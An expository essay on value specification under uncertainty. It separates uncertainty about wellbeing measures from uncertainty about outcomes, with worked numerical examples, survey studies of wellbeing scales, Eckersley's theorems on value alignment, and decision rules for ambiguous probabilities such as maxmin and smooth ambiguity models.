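# Uncertainty about how to measure wellbeing and uncertainty about outcomes in value specification

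## Wellbeing measures, outcome probabilities and how an action is scored

Value specification means stating formally what a decision-maker, human or machine, should treat as better or worse. One long-standing approach, which philosophers and economists call welfarism, ranks outcomes only by how well off people are in them. An outcome is a full description of how things turn out, before anyone assigns it a value. To compare two actions, a welfarist needs a way to measure each person's wellbeing in each outcome, and probabilities for the outcomes each action may bring about.

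Measure uncertainty is not knowing which wellbeing measure is correct, even if the outcome is fully known. Outcome uncertainty is not knowing which outcome an action will produce, or with what probability. Most practical decisions involve both. A health ministry may not know how many lives a screening programme will save, or how much an extra year in poor health is worth to the person who lives it. The two are easy to confuse because both affect the same final score.

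### The parts of the calculation

Welfare economists have a standard framework for this kind of scoring. In *Measuring Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler divides it into three components: a wellbeing measure, a rule for ranking outcomes by everyone's wellbeing, and a procedure for ranking policies whose outcomes are uncertain.

The wellbeing measure, w, assigns a number to how well off each person is in an outcome, so w_i(x) is the wellbeing of person i in outcome x. No analyst can describe a complete possible history of the world, so the outcomes in a study are simplified models. In *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, Adler builds each outcome from bundles of attributes, one bundle per person, and the measure assigns a number to each bundle. The attributes include income, health and leisure, ideally over a whole lifetime. The framework is neutral on whether wellbeing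 consists in experiences, satisfied preferences or objective goods.

The ranking rule is the social welfare function, W. A utilitarian W adds up everyone's numbers. A prioritarian W gives more weight to a gain the worse off the person who receives it. It does this by applying a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, to each number before adding. Suppose two people could have wellbeing of 25 and 81, or 50 each. The utilitarian W ranks the unequal outcome higher, because 106 is more than 100. The square-root prioritarian W ranks the equal outcome higher, because twice the square root of 50 is about 14.14, while 5 + 9 is 14. Adler regards the choice between such rules as an ethical one that technical work on the numbers will not settle.

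The term p(x|a) is the probability of outcome x if the decision-maker takes action a. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, treats this probability as a degree of belief and leaves open how to compute it. Causal decision theorists would add up the probabilities of the background conditions that the choice cannot influence and under which a leads to x. Evidential decision theorists would use the probability of x given that one chooses a. Adler assumes precise probabilities throughout and sets aside cases with weaker evidence.

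With these parts the score of an action is

V(a) = Σₓ p(x|a) · W(w₁(x), …, wₙ(x))

For each possible outcome of an action, W combines every person's wellbeing into one number. The action's score, V, is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. The action with the highest V is the best.

The formula scores each outcome as a whole and then averages the scores, which welfare economists call the ex post approach. The ex ante approach instead calculates each person's expected wellbeing and then applies the ranking rule. The two give the same answer for a utilitarian, because sums can be taken in any order, but they can differ for a prioritarian. Adler compares a policy that gives two people wellbeing of 50 each for certain with a gamble that has equal chances of giving them 25 and 81 or 81 and 25. Under the square-root rule, the certain policy scores about 14.14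 on either approach. It ranks higher ex post, because both possible results of the gamble score 14. The gamble ranks higher ex ante, because each person's expected wellbeing is 53, and twice the square root of 53 is about 14.56.

Adler favors the ex post approach. He argues that if one policy is certain to lead to a better outcome than another, it must be better, and that however the gamble turns out, someone would have been better off with the 50. His view requires rejecting a gamble from which both people expect to gain, and he concedes that others may find this unacceptable.

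### What a wellbeing number must support

The formula multiplies wellbeing numbers by probabilities and adds the results, so it is not enough for the numbers to rank lives correctly. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, distinguish kinds of scale for the strength of moral reasons, and the same distinctions apply to wellbeing. On an ordinal scale only the order has meaning, so any relabelling that preserves the order is equally good. Suppose three lives have wellbeing 0, 3 and 10. A gamble with a one-in-five chance of the best life, and the worst life otherwise, has an expected value of 2, which is less than the middle life's 3. If the best life is relabelled as 100, the order of the three lives is unchanged, but the gamble's expected value rises to 20, which is more than the middle life's 3.

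The formula needs at least an interval scale, on which differences can be compared, so that it is meaningful to say that the step from 3 to 10 is more than twice the step from 0 to 3. The numbers on such a scale can be relabelled only by multiplying them all by a positive constant and then adding a constant to each, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Expected values are converted in the same way and keep their order.

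The wellbeing numbers must also be comparable between people. If one could only compare a person's life with other lives the same person might have, one could rescale each person's numbers separately without losing any information. Adler gives an example with four people. Their wellbeing is 9, 25, 49 and 1 in one outcome, a total of 84, and 4, 25, 16 and 36 in another, a total of 81. He then rescales each person's numbers by a different constant, which preserves every comparison between the lives one person might have. The totals become 646.9 and 14,638.6, so the ranking reverses, mostly because the last person's numbers went up 400-fold. Prioritarian rules have the same problem. Adler reports that without comparisons between people, the only rules that avoid it are dictatorial ones, under which a single person's wellbeing decides the ranking.

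Some economists conclude that the whole framework should be abandoned. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, reply with the Same History Principle: two people with the same attributes and the same preferences are equally well off. This is hard to deny, at least if attributes and preferences cover everything that affects wellbeing. The principle also extends to differences in wellbeing. Suppose Stacey would gain more from change A than from change B, and Thom's possible lives before and after a change match hers before and after B. Then Stacey would gain more from A than Thom would from his change. But the principle compares only people whose histories match, so comparing people with different preferences requires another method to connect their wellbeing scales. Adler and Decancq describe two competing methods.

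A utilitarian comparing outcomes that contain the same people doesn't need a meaningful zero point for wellbeing, since adding a constant to everyone's number raises every total equally. A zero point is needed when the number of people varies. Adler compares an outcome with one person at 10 to an outcome with two people at 3 each. The totals are 10 and 6, but adding 15 to every person's number changes them to 25 and 36, which reverses the ranking.

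Prioritarian rankings can depend on where zero is set on the wellbeing scale, even with a fixed population. In the earlier choice between 25 and 81 or 50 each, adding 100 to all four numbers makes the square-root rule switch to the unequal outcome (about 24.63 against 24.49). There is no natural place to put the zero. It could be a life exactly as good as never existing, or a life just good enough that adding it to the population counts as neither gain nor loss. Adler advises stating which one the analysis uses and why.

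### Telling the two uncertainties apart

A simple test separates doubts about outcomes from doubts about value. Suppose you knew exactly what would happen. Would the doubt remain?

Outcome uncertainty is uncertainty about what will happen, such as a surgeon's doubt about whether an operation will restore a patient's hearing. It includes doubt about the operation's success rate, because someone who knew the result would no longer need the rate. Measure uncertainty is uncertainty about how to measure wellbeing, and it can remain even when the outcomes are known. Suppose a man could spend his last years on a drug that keeps him content but leaves him unable to finish the book he most wants to write. His family could know everything about his life with and without the drug, including his feelings and wishes, and still not know which life is better for him.

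MacAskill and colleagues isolate moral uncertainty in the same way. In their example, Alice can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money could do, but still does not know whether she is obliged to give it away. She is unsure about her duty rather than about how well off anyone is, but the reasoning has the same structure.

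Adler and Decancq count a person's preferences, along with her attributes, as part of her history in an outcome. On that view, uncertainty about what someone prefers is outcome uncertainty, though it can look like uncertainty about the measure. For example, doctors may not know whether a patient who cannot communicate would rather have a longer life with pain or a shorter one without it. Even if they could predict her symptoms under each treatment to the hour, they might be unsure which treatment is better for her because they would not know her preference, which is also a fact about the outcome. They would be uncertain about the measure if they doubted whether getting what she prefers is what makes her life go well.

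The test is only as good as the description of the outcome. An analyst who lists income and health but leaves out preferences will mistake the doctors' problem, which is a missing fact, for doubt about w. Uncertainty about what a person wants may also be partly factual and partly normative. Adler and Decancq want the measure to use "laundered" preferences, those a person would have if well informed and consistent. What someone misled by false news would want with better information is a difficult factual question. But no amount of foresight would settle which corrections are legitimate, such as whether to remove sadistic preferences, because that question is normative.

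Some doubts that survive the test concern the social welfare function, W, rather than the wellbeing measure. MacAskill and colleagues describe a government that knows a carbon tax would make people alive now worse off and people in the future better off on balance. Its members do not know how to weigh one group against the other, and a perfect wellbeing measure would not help them. This is aggregation uncertainty, which means not knowing which W is right even if everyone's wellbeing is known. It is a third source of doubt, but one can set it aside by holding W fixed while studying the other two.

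### A worked example

A small case is enough to put numbers on measure uncertainty and outcome uncertainty together. Only one person's wellbeing is at stake, and W is the plain sum, so W simply returns that person's number. (A prioritarian W would not be so neutral, since a square-root rule reduces a wellbeing of 10 to about 3.2 even when nobody else is involved.)

Action A either succeeds or fails. Its probability of success is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the decision-maker has equal credence (degree of belief expressed as a probability) in each. Success is worth 10 on measure H, which counts felt experience, and 4 on measure D, which counts the satisfaction of preferences. For example, A could be a treatment that greatly relieves pain, for someone who cares more about other things than about being free of pain. Failure is worth 0 on both measures. Action B gives 3 for certain on both. The decision-maker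 has equal credence in H and D, and which measure is correct is independent of A's probability of success, so learning one would be no evidence about the other. In this example, a unit on H is also worth the same as a unit on D, which is a substantial assumption about any two real measures.

Each combination of measure and success probability therefore has credence 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Since failure contributes nothing, A's score in each combination is the probability of success times the value of success.

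| Correct measure | Probability that A succeeds | Credence | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 3 |
| H | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 3 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 3 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 3 |
| **Mean, weighted by credence** | | | **3.5** | **3** |

A beats B in only one of the four combinations, ties in one and loses in two, but it has the higher mean because the 7 makes up for the losses.

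If the decision-maker knew that A would succeed, they might still doubt whether success was worth 10 (on H) or 4 (on D), but A would be the better choice either way, because both numbers are above B's score of 3. If they knew that A would fail, B would be better on both measures. The choice of measure affects the decision here only while the outcome is uncertain. Averaged over the two success probabilities, A scores 5 on H and 2 on D, so A is better than B on H but worse on D.

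## Uncertainty about how to measure wellbeing

In the worked example, A was better than B on one measure and worse on the other, so doubt about which measure to use was enough to leave the decision open. Those two measures came from different theories of what makes a life go well. But analysts who share a theory can also get different numbers, because they have to choose the theory's parameters, interpret survey answers, set a zero point and compare wellbeing between people. More data would settle some of these disagreements but wouldn't affect others.

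### Where the doubt comes from

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. On experience theories, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. On preference theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, at least when her wants are informed and consistent. Objective-good theories list things that benefit people whether or not they want them, and these lists vary considerably. Adler and Decancq cite one by John Finnis that includes play and religion, and one by Guy Fletcher that includes virtue and self-respect.

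Adler and Decancq favor preferences because they value autonomy. If Philippe prefers his present life to the one a policy would give him, a planner who scores the new life higher replaces his judgement about his own life with hers. Comparisons between people are harder for this view. A preference-based measure can place someone who is richer and healthier below someone who is poorer and sicker, if the richer person cares much more about the health she still lacks. Adler and Decancq cite a 2003 result by Fleurbaey and Trannoy, which implies that only a measure that doesn't depend on preferences will always rank a person with more of everything as better off.

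The philosopher Daniel Hausman has proposed a way to measure wellbeing without first choosing a theory of it. Policymakers could treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, provided that people know their options, judge their own interests competently and choose for their own benefit. To tell when these conditions hold, policymakers would rely on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, objects that the same platitudes support life-satisfaction surveys and objective indicators just as well. The choice of measure matters only when the measures favor different policies, and in those cases Hausman's account gives no reason to trust choices over the rest. Collecting more of each kind of evidence would measure the disagreement more precisely but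 not resolve it.

A theory also needs parameters before it yields numbers. One common preference-based measure is equivalent income, which is the income that, combined with a fixed reference level of health and other non-income goods, a person would find as good as her actual life. Suppose Ana and Ben each have €2,000 a month and the same bad back. Ana would give up €800 a month to be in perfect health, and Ben would give up €200. If the reference is perfect health, their equivalent incomes are €1,200 and €1,800, so Ben counts as better off. If the reference is a bad back, both have an equivalent income of €2,000 and count as equally well off. We can find out by survey how much each of them would pay, but not which reference to use. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, as reported by Adler and Decancq, favor perfect health because they think one can compare the incomes of people with no health problems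 without asking how much each person cares about health.

The choice of theory may matter more than the choice of method within it. Adler and Decancq describe a study of about 20,000 people in Germany, in which Decancq and Neumann compared two preference-based measures, equivalent income and one that uses people's attitudes to gambles, with income, an objective index and life satisfaction. The two preference-based measures were closer to each other than to the other three, both in how they ranked people and in the kind of people they placed in the bottom tenth. This may not hold everywhere, since Schokkaert and Decancq found substantial differences between the same two measures when they studied whether Russia made social progress between 1995 and 2005.

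Measures based on life-satisfaction surveys depend on how people use the scale. An optimist may answer 8 and a pessimist 6 when their lives are equally good. People may also differ on whether the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 8 to 9. Researchers can study these differences, for example by asking everyone to rate the same fictional people. More data would help more with this problem than with any other source of uncertainty about the measure.

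Data would help less with choosing the zero point. *Matthew D. Adler*, Voorhoeve's review of Adler's book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, reports that Adler sets zero at a life exactly as good as never existing. The review also describes a measure from health economics on which zero is death at a young age. Researchers could use interviews to find out where people place either point, for example by asking which illnesses they consider worse than death, but the answers could not show which point a prioritarian should use.

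Comparisons between people also raise both factual and ethical questions. Voorhoeve describes an evaluator, Zelda, who must judge whether Arthur is better off as an Epicurean philosopher than Bob is as a Lutheran preacher. The economist John Harsanyi would have her imagine that she might turn out to be either man and ask which she would rather be. Adler objects that Zelda could not take on Arthur's body, memories and desires without ceasing to exist, so she cannot answer out of self-interest. Voorhoeve replies that she could imagine that she is already one of the two men but has amnesia, though he accepts that this fails if psychological connections are what matter in survival.

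Harsanyi also assumed that rational people would all make the same comparisons. Adler thinks this is indefensible, because the comparisons depend on each evaluator's view of the good life. A survey of these views would record the disagreement without showing who is right.

### How far survey findings depend on the scale

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that one can reverse almost any finding from wellbeing surveys by stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others, while keeping the answers in the same order. Suppose half the people in one town answer 3 and half answer 8, while everyone in another town answers 5. The first town has the higher mean, 5.5 against 5. But if the answer 8 stands for a level of 6, the first town's mean falls to 4.5, and the second town's is higher.

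This cannot happen if the first town's answers are at least as high as the second's at every point in the distribution, from the least satisfied residents to the most satisfied. But each answer also covers a range of feelings. If everyone in both towns answers 5, the towns could still differ in where people fall within that range, and no one could tell from the survey.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested how much of this matters in practice. They first ran an experiment on how respondents interpret survey scales, and found departures from even spacing, but only mild ones. Then they replicated more than 30,000 estimates from over 80 papers in leading economics journals and checked what happened to each when they relaxed the assumption of even spacing. Under mild departures, the direction of an effect rarely changed. Statistical significance and the relative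 sizes of effects became unreliable even under modest ones. (These results are from the version of July 2025, and Kaiser and Lepinteur revised the paper in June 2026.)

The two results are compatible. Bond and Lang allowed any stretching that preserves order, while Kaiser and Lepinteur asked what happens under the kind of stretching people seem to do. Kaiser and Lepinteur also cite Kaiser and Vendrik (2023), who traced reversals to effects that differ across the distribution, such as a change that helps people with low wellbeing and harms people with high wellbeing.

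The scoring formula requires the sizes of differences in wellbeing as well as the direction of effects. Direction alone is enough to say that unemployment lowers life satisfaction. But an analyst who wants to know how much income would make up for losing a job has to divide one estimated effect by another, and even modest stretching makes such ratios unreliable.

Even if people spaced the scale evenly, a step near the bottom might matter more to them than a step near the top. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, tried to estimate how much more. They recruited 300 people in the UK, with quotas for age, sex and party support. Participants read and rated descriptions of five lives, ranging from one with a dream job, a close family and daily sport to one with disability, loneliness and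 trouble paying the bills. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

Participants then chose between one of these lives for certain and a gamble between a better life and a worse one. In some questions the gamble was a medical decision about themselves. In others it was a policy that would leave some people better off and others worse off, and participants did not know which group they would be in. Whenever someone refused a gamble, the researchers lowered the chance of the worse result, from one in two down to one in a million if necessary.

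The point at which a person accepts the gamble shows how she values the steps between lives. If U is the value of a life to her and she is indifferent when the worse life has probability p, then

U(certain) = p · U(worse) + (1 − p) · U(better)

This means the step down is worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the step up. For someone who refused at one in two and accepted at one in five, the researchers put p at about 0.32, which makes the step down worth about 2.2 times as much. The median ratio was also 2.2 for personal gambles that did not involve death, and 4.0 for the equivalent policies. Neither ratio was clearly related to political views.

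The researchers applied these values to UK life satisfaction in 2023, which had a mean of 7.45. They calculated the level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. With the values from personal gambles, this level was 6.99 using the mean values and 6.80 using the median values. With the values from policy choices, it was 6.53 and 5.69 respectively.

That range is too wide to treat as uncertainty about the wellbeing measure alone. Someone who rejects an unequal policy may dislike inequality itself, and that dislike belongs in the social welfare function, W. The personal gambles are better evidence about w, but only if people are neutral about risks to wellbeing. A participant might value every step equally but dislike taking chances. People may also overweight small probabilities. When Cooper and colleagues corrected for this using typical values from earlier research,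 the largest gap from the mean shrank from 1.76 points to 0.74. They found no research that had tested such corrections for probabilities below one in a hundred, so the corrected figure is an extrapolation.

### Averages and unanimous rankings

The simplest way to represent doubt about the measure is to give each candidate measure a credence. The mean measure is the average of the candidates, weighted by credence. In the worked example, success is worth 7 on the mean measure, so A ranks above B.

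This ranking depends on the credences. A scores 5 on H and 2 on D, so if the credence in H is c, its mean score is 2 + 3c. That is higher than B's 3 only when c is above one third. It is hard to say what would justify a credence of 0.4 in a theory of wellbeing rather than 0.3. Averaging also requires a common unit for the two measures.

An analyst who cannot defend precise credences can instead keep a set of admissible measures, and conclude that x is better than y only if x ranks higher on every measure in the set. The economist Amartya Sen developed this idea in 1970 for cases in which analysts can compare different people's gains and losses only roughly. Adler uses it for disagreement about wellbeing. In his version, as Voorhoeve sets it out, U is a set of functions, each of which assigns wellbeing numbers to everyone. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if and only if

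Σᵢ g(uᵢ(x)) ≥ Σᵢ g(uᵢ(y)) for every u in U

Here g is the function that gives extra weight to the worse off, such as the square root.

Suppose the admissible measures in the worked example are H and D. On both, success is better than B's certain result, and B's result is better than failure, so the rule ranks all three outcomes. It does not rank the two actions, because the distances between the outcomes differ on H and D. A would be better on both measures if its probability of success were above 0.75, and B would be better on both if that probability were below 0.3, but the rule does not rank the actions between those values.

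The rule does not need credences or a common unit, because it never compares a score on one measure with a score on another. The drawback is that any admissible measure, however little credence it gets, can block a ranking. Adding a measure to the set can remove rankings but never create new ones.

Voorhoeve worries that Adler's set is too varied. An Epicurean ranks lives by their pleasure, and someone who believes with Luther that the point of life is suffering will rank them very differently. If both views are admissible, the rule may be unable to rank most policies. Voorhoeve suggests that governments could adopt a public standard of wellbeing without claiming that it is the correct one.

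His example is the health measure on which death at a young age counts as 0 for everyone and a healthy life of 90 years counts as 1. The value of 90 years in some other state of health is the probability p at which the person would be indifferent between that life and a gamble with a chance p of 90 healthy years and 1 − p of dying young. Being unable to feel pleasure could then be terrible for the Epicurean and a minor harm for the Lutheran. The measure makes every pair of lives comparable, but by stipulating that the two endpoints are worth the same to everyone, which is one of the things in dispute.

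### An interval for each person

People can also be unsure how to compare their own possible lives. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) represents this uncertainty by giving each person an interval of equivalent incomes instead of a single number.

They surveyed 2,050 Dutch adults, who compared their own lives with alternatives in which they had perfect health and social relations but less income. For someone with €2,000 a month, the first alternative offered €1,000. If she preferred it, her equivalent income had to be below €1,000, and the next alternative offered €500. Each choice halved the interval, for up to ten rounds. Respondents could answer "Don't know", which ended the process. If the respondent in the example did so at €500, her interval would run from 0 to €1,000.

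About 26 percent of respondents answered "Don't know" at some point. Most of the others finished with intervals only a few euros wide.

A government that wants to find the worst-off people has to turn each interval into a number. Burone and Decancq propose four axioms for doing this:

- People with the same interval have the same wellbeing.
- If one person's bounds are both at least as high as another's, her wellbeing is at least as high.
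- If a person's two bounds are equal, her wellbeing is that number.
- When an interval widens in both directions, wellbeing stays the same if α times the rise in the upper bound equals (1 − α) times the fall in the lower bound, where α is a fixed number from 0 to 1.

They prove that the only measures that satisfy all four have the form

w = (1 − α) · lower bound + α · upper bound

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this kind of weighting in 1951 for decisions under ignorance. The proof is short when α is strictly between 0 and 1. For an interval from l to u, let s = (1 − α)l + αu. Then α(u − s) = (1 − α)(s − l). By the axiom about widening, a person with this interval is therefore as well off as a person whose bounds are both s, so both have wellbeing s.

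The theorem's result comes mostly from the axiom about widening, which already assumes that the trade-off between the bounds is linear and that the weight is the same for everyone. Burone and Decancq say they chose these restrictions for simplicity. The other three axioms do not require them. The geometric mean of the two bounds, for instance, satisfies all three. The theorem also does not determine α, and Burone and Decancq regard choosing it as a normative decision that further surveys could not settle.

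The choice of α can determine who counts as worse off. Suppose one person's interval runs from €600 to €1,800 and another's from €900 to €1,000. The first person is worse off if α is below about 0.27, and the second if it is higher.

In the Dutch sample, fewer than half of the people in the bottom tenth by their lower bounds were also in the bottom tenth by their upper bounds (the paper gives both 42 and 45 percent). When Burone and Decancq used lower bounds, 65 percent of the worst-off group had answered "Don't know", and the group's average income was €1,606 a month, not far below the sample's average of €1,798. When they used upper bounds, 20 percent had answered "Don't know" and the average income was €1,075. In this sample, using lower bounds as a precaution, which means assuming the worst about each person, gave priority mostly to people who found the comparison difficult, many of whom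 had fairly ordinary incomes.

One could avoid choosing α by counting one person as better off than another only if she is better off at every α. This rule left about 11 percent of pairs unranked. More rounds of questions would not help rank these pairs, because their order depends on α.

Burone and Decancq take no position on why people answer "Don't know". A respondent may have a preference she has not yet worked out, in which case better questions might narrow her interval, or she may have no preference to discover. Carelessness seems unlikely to explain most of these answers, because respondents took longer over them and people in worse health, who had to imagine a larger change in their lives, gave them more often.

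### Two theorems about unavoidable uncertainty

The uncertainty discussed so far comes from a lack of evidence or agreement. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, shows that anyone who finds certain ethical principles compelling must be uncertain about some of them. He argues that AI systems and rigid bureaucracies that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not pursue an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes with certainty.

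He starts from results in population ethics in which plausible principles lead to a cycle. One example, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, begins with a population of very happy people. Suppose we make them happier still and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. By the first principle, this does not make things worse. By the second, it would be at least as good if the same total number of people were all equally well off, at a level only slightly above that of the people just added. By the third, it would be better to raise everyone in this equal population a little. By the fourth, the original population is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, including the one just reached. The original population would then be better than itself, which is impossible, so no complete ranking of populations can satisfy all four principles.

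Eckersley's first theorem is about rankings that leave some pairs of outcomes incomparable. Under the theorem, at least two of the principles must remain uncertain, so giving up a single comparison, such as the one between the happy population and the last population, is not enough to break the cycle.

To prove it, call the outcomes w₁ to wₙ, where each must be at least as good as the one before and w₁ must be at least as good as wₙ. Suppose that only the comparison between w₁ and wₙ is uncertain. The others hold, so w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ wₙ, and by transitivity wₙ is at least as good as w₁. This makes the two comparable, which contradicts the assumption. Two uncertain comparisons can be enough to avoid the contradiction. In Arrhenius's example, one could treat the original population as incomparable with both the enlarged population and the last one, and the remaining populations then form a consistent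 order.

The second theorem replaces incomparability with probabilities. Suppose that some complete ranking is correct but nobody knows which, and let P(a better than b) be the probability that the correct ranking puts a above b. If n principles form a cycle, at least one of them is violated with probability 1/n or more. Eckersley derives this from inequalities between the pairwise probabilities. A quicker proof is that every complete ranking violates at least one of the n principles, so their probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and cannot all be below 1/n.

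With Arrhenius's four principles, then, at least one has a 25 percent or greater chance of being violated. Someone who is 90 percent confident in each of the first three can be at most 30 percent confident in the fourth. For n principles, the highest chance of violation is at least 1/n, and it equals 1/n when credence is spread equally over n rankings that each violate a different principle.

Eckersley suggests that a system could use such probabilities to choose the action most likely to be best, if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise ask for human supervision. However, the probability that a is better than b does not reflect how much better a might be, so a small chance of a very large improvement counts the same as an equal chance of a slight one.

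Both theorems concern aggregation uncertainty, since Arrhenius's example specifies how well off everyone is and only the ranking of the populations is uncertain. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between different notions of wellbeing, or between wellbeing and goods such as freedom and fairness, but he does not prove that they occur.

The theorem compares states of the world, which leaves no outcomes to predict, so P(a better than b) reflects only uncertainty about which state is better. But Eckersley also recommends these probabilities for systems that do not clearly separate their objectives from their predictions. In those systems, the same probability can also include uncertainty about what will happen.

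In the worked example, A turns out better than B if it succeeds and worse if it fails, whichever measure is correct. The probability that A turns out better is therefore 0.5, and the uncertainty is entirely about the outcome. Suppose a third action is certain to produce an outcome worth 5 on H and 2 on D. The probability that it is better than B is also 0.5, but the uncertainty is entirely about which measure is correct. The two probabilities alone do not distinguish these cases. A medical trial might show whether A is likely to succeed, but no trial would show whether the third action is better than B.

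## Uncertainty about what an action will bring about

A medical trial could show that A works 70 percent of the time, but not whether it will work for the next patient. In the worked example, the decision-maker is also unsure of the success rate itself, which could be 0.3 or 0.7. The list of possible outcomes may also leave some out, such as a side effect that nobody has thought of.

### Averaging over the candidate distributions

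An expected-value maximiser handles doubt about the distribution by averaging. If μⱼ is the credence in candidate distribution pⱼ, the predictive distribution is

p̄(x|a) = Σⱼ μⱼ · pⱼ(x|a)

In the example, the predictive probability of success is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. On the mean measure, where success is worth 7, A scores 2.1 if the rate is 0.3 and 4.9 if it is 0.7. The average of these scores is 3.5, which is also 0.5 × 7. The two calculations always agree, because (writing W(x) for the value of outcome x)

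Σⱼ μⱼ Σₓ pⱼ(x|a) · W(x) = Σₓ p̄(x|a) · W(x)

So someone who is sure that the rate is 0.5 and someone torn between 0.3 and 0.7 will make the same choice.

This holds for a single choice but not for a series. If the success rate is known to be 0.5, one success doesn't change the probability of the next. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, one success raises the credence in 0.7 from 0.5 to 0.7, and the probability of a second success rises from 0.5 to 0.58.

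Averaging the candidate distributions doesn't account for unlisted outcomes, since every distribution leaves them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes three ways people can miss an outcome. They may lack the concepts to describe it, may never have thought of it, or may know of it but fail to think of it when they decide. Neolithic people, for instance, could hardly have asked the right questions about their effects on the twenty-first century. An analyst can add an entry for "something else" and guess its probability, but the scoring formula also requires a figure for how well off everyone would be in that case.

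### Bets on urns

Averaging treats a fair coin's 0.5 probability the same as a 0.5 midway between two guesses, but many people treat them differently. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that these people's choices can be deliberate and orderly even though no probabilities fit them.

In one of his cases there are two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known ratio. If they were maximising expected value, they would have to think that red and black each have a probability below 0.5 in the unknown urn, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

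Another case uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio.

| Bet wins $100 if the ball is | Probability of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, an axiom of expected utility theory. Under this principle, a result that two actions share in some event should not affect which action is better. The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow (nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second), so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer red or yellow to black or yellow.

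Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, which means that the evidence is too poor to support one precise probability distribution. Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, reports that many experiments have confirmed that people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones. That does not make the preference rational, but he gives two arguments in its favor. First, nobody can be required to find a precise, non-arbitrary probability if the evidence doesn't supply one. Second, someone who has a best estimate need not act on it alone when the evidence leaves other estimates open.

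Bradley gives the example of a doctor choosing between two treatments. The older one has a long record and an 85 percent chance of success. The newer one worked in 88 percent of cases, but in far fewer trials. Bradley thinks it would be reasonable for the doctor to choose the older treatment. The example is not decisive, because an expected-value maximiser might make the same choice. If the trial patients differed from her own, the doctor could lower her estimate for the new treatment to 80 percent and choose the old one without any special dislike of ambiguity. Bradley and the expected-value maximiser disagree about a doctor whose best estimate for the new treatment is still 88 percent after she has considered such differences and the smaller number of trials.

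### Two rules for ambiguous probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that a person with too little information for one distribution should consider a set of them, C, and judge each action by its lowest expected value:

V(a) = min over p in C of Σₓ p(x|a) · W(x)

In the worked example, A's lowest expected value is 2.1, so B is better, with a score of 3. The rule also fits the choices between the two urns. If the unknown urn could contain anything from 40 to 60 red balls, a bet on either colour has a worst-case expected payoff of $40, compared with $50 for the known urn.

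Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences, two of which distinguish it. The first is that if a person likes two actions equally, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has an even chance of winning whatever the unknown urn contains, so mixing protects her against its contents. The second is that mixing both actions with the same certain result does not change which is better. Expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any action, so a mixture of two equally good actions can never be better than either. Together with standard conditions such as transitivity, the two conditions are equivalent to following the worst-case rule for some set of distributions. The theorem does not determine which distributions belong in the set, and which action is better can depend on that choice.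 If the success rate had to be between 0.45 and 0.7, A's lowest score would be 3.15 and A would be better than B.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, object that the set mixes up what a person believes with how cautious she is. A wide set could mean that she knows little or that she is very cautious. If one takes the set to represent only her information, she must be as cautious as possible, because only the worst distribution counts. Their own rule gives each candidate distribution a credence μⱼ and applies an increasing function φ to its expected value before averaging:

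V(a) = Σⱼ μⱼ · φ( Σₓ pⱼ(x|a) · W(x) )

If φ is a straight line, this ranks actions exactly as the predictive distribution does. If φ is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, a loss in expected value under one distribution counts for more than an equal gain under another. With the square root, for example, a $100 bet on an urn that is equally likely to be all red or all black scores 5, while the same bet on an urn known to be half red and half black scores about 7.07.

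Klibanoff and colleagues single out the form φ(v) = −e^(−kv)/k, where a larger k means stronger aversion to ambiguity. For the worked example, the table shows the certain score that would be as good as A.

| k | Certain score as good as A | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3.50 | A |
| 0.1 | 3.40 | A |
| 0.5 | 3.05 | A |
| 1 | 2.73 | B |
| Very large | 2.10 | B |

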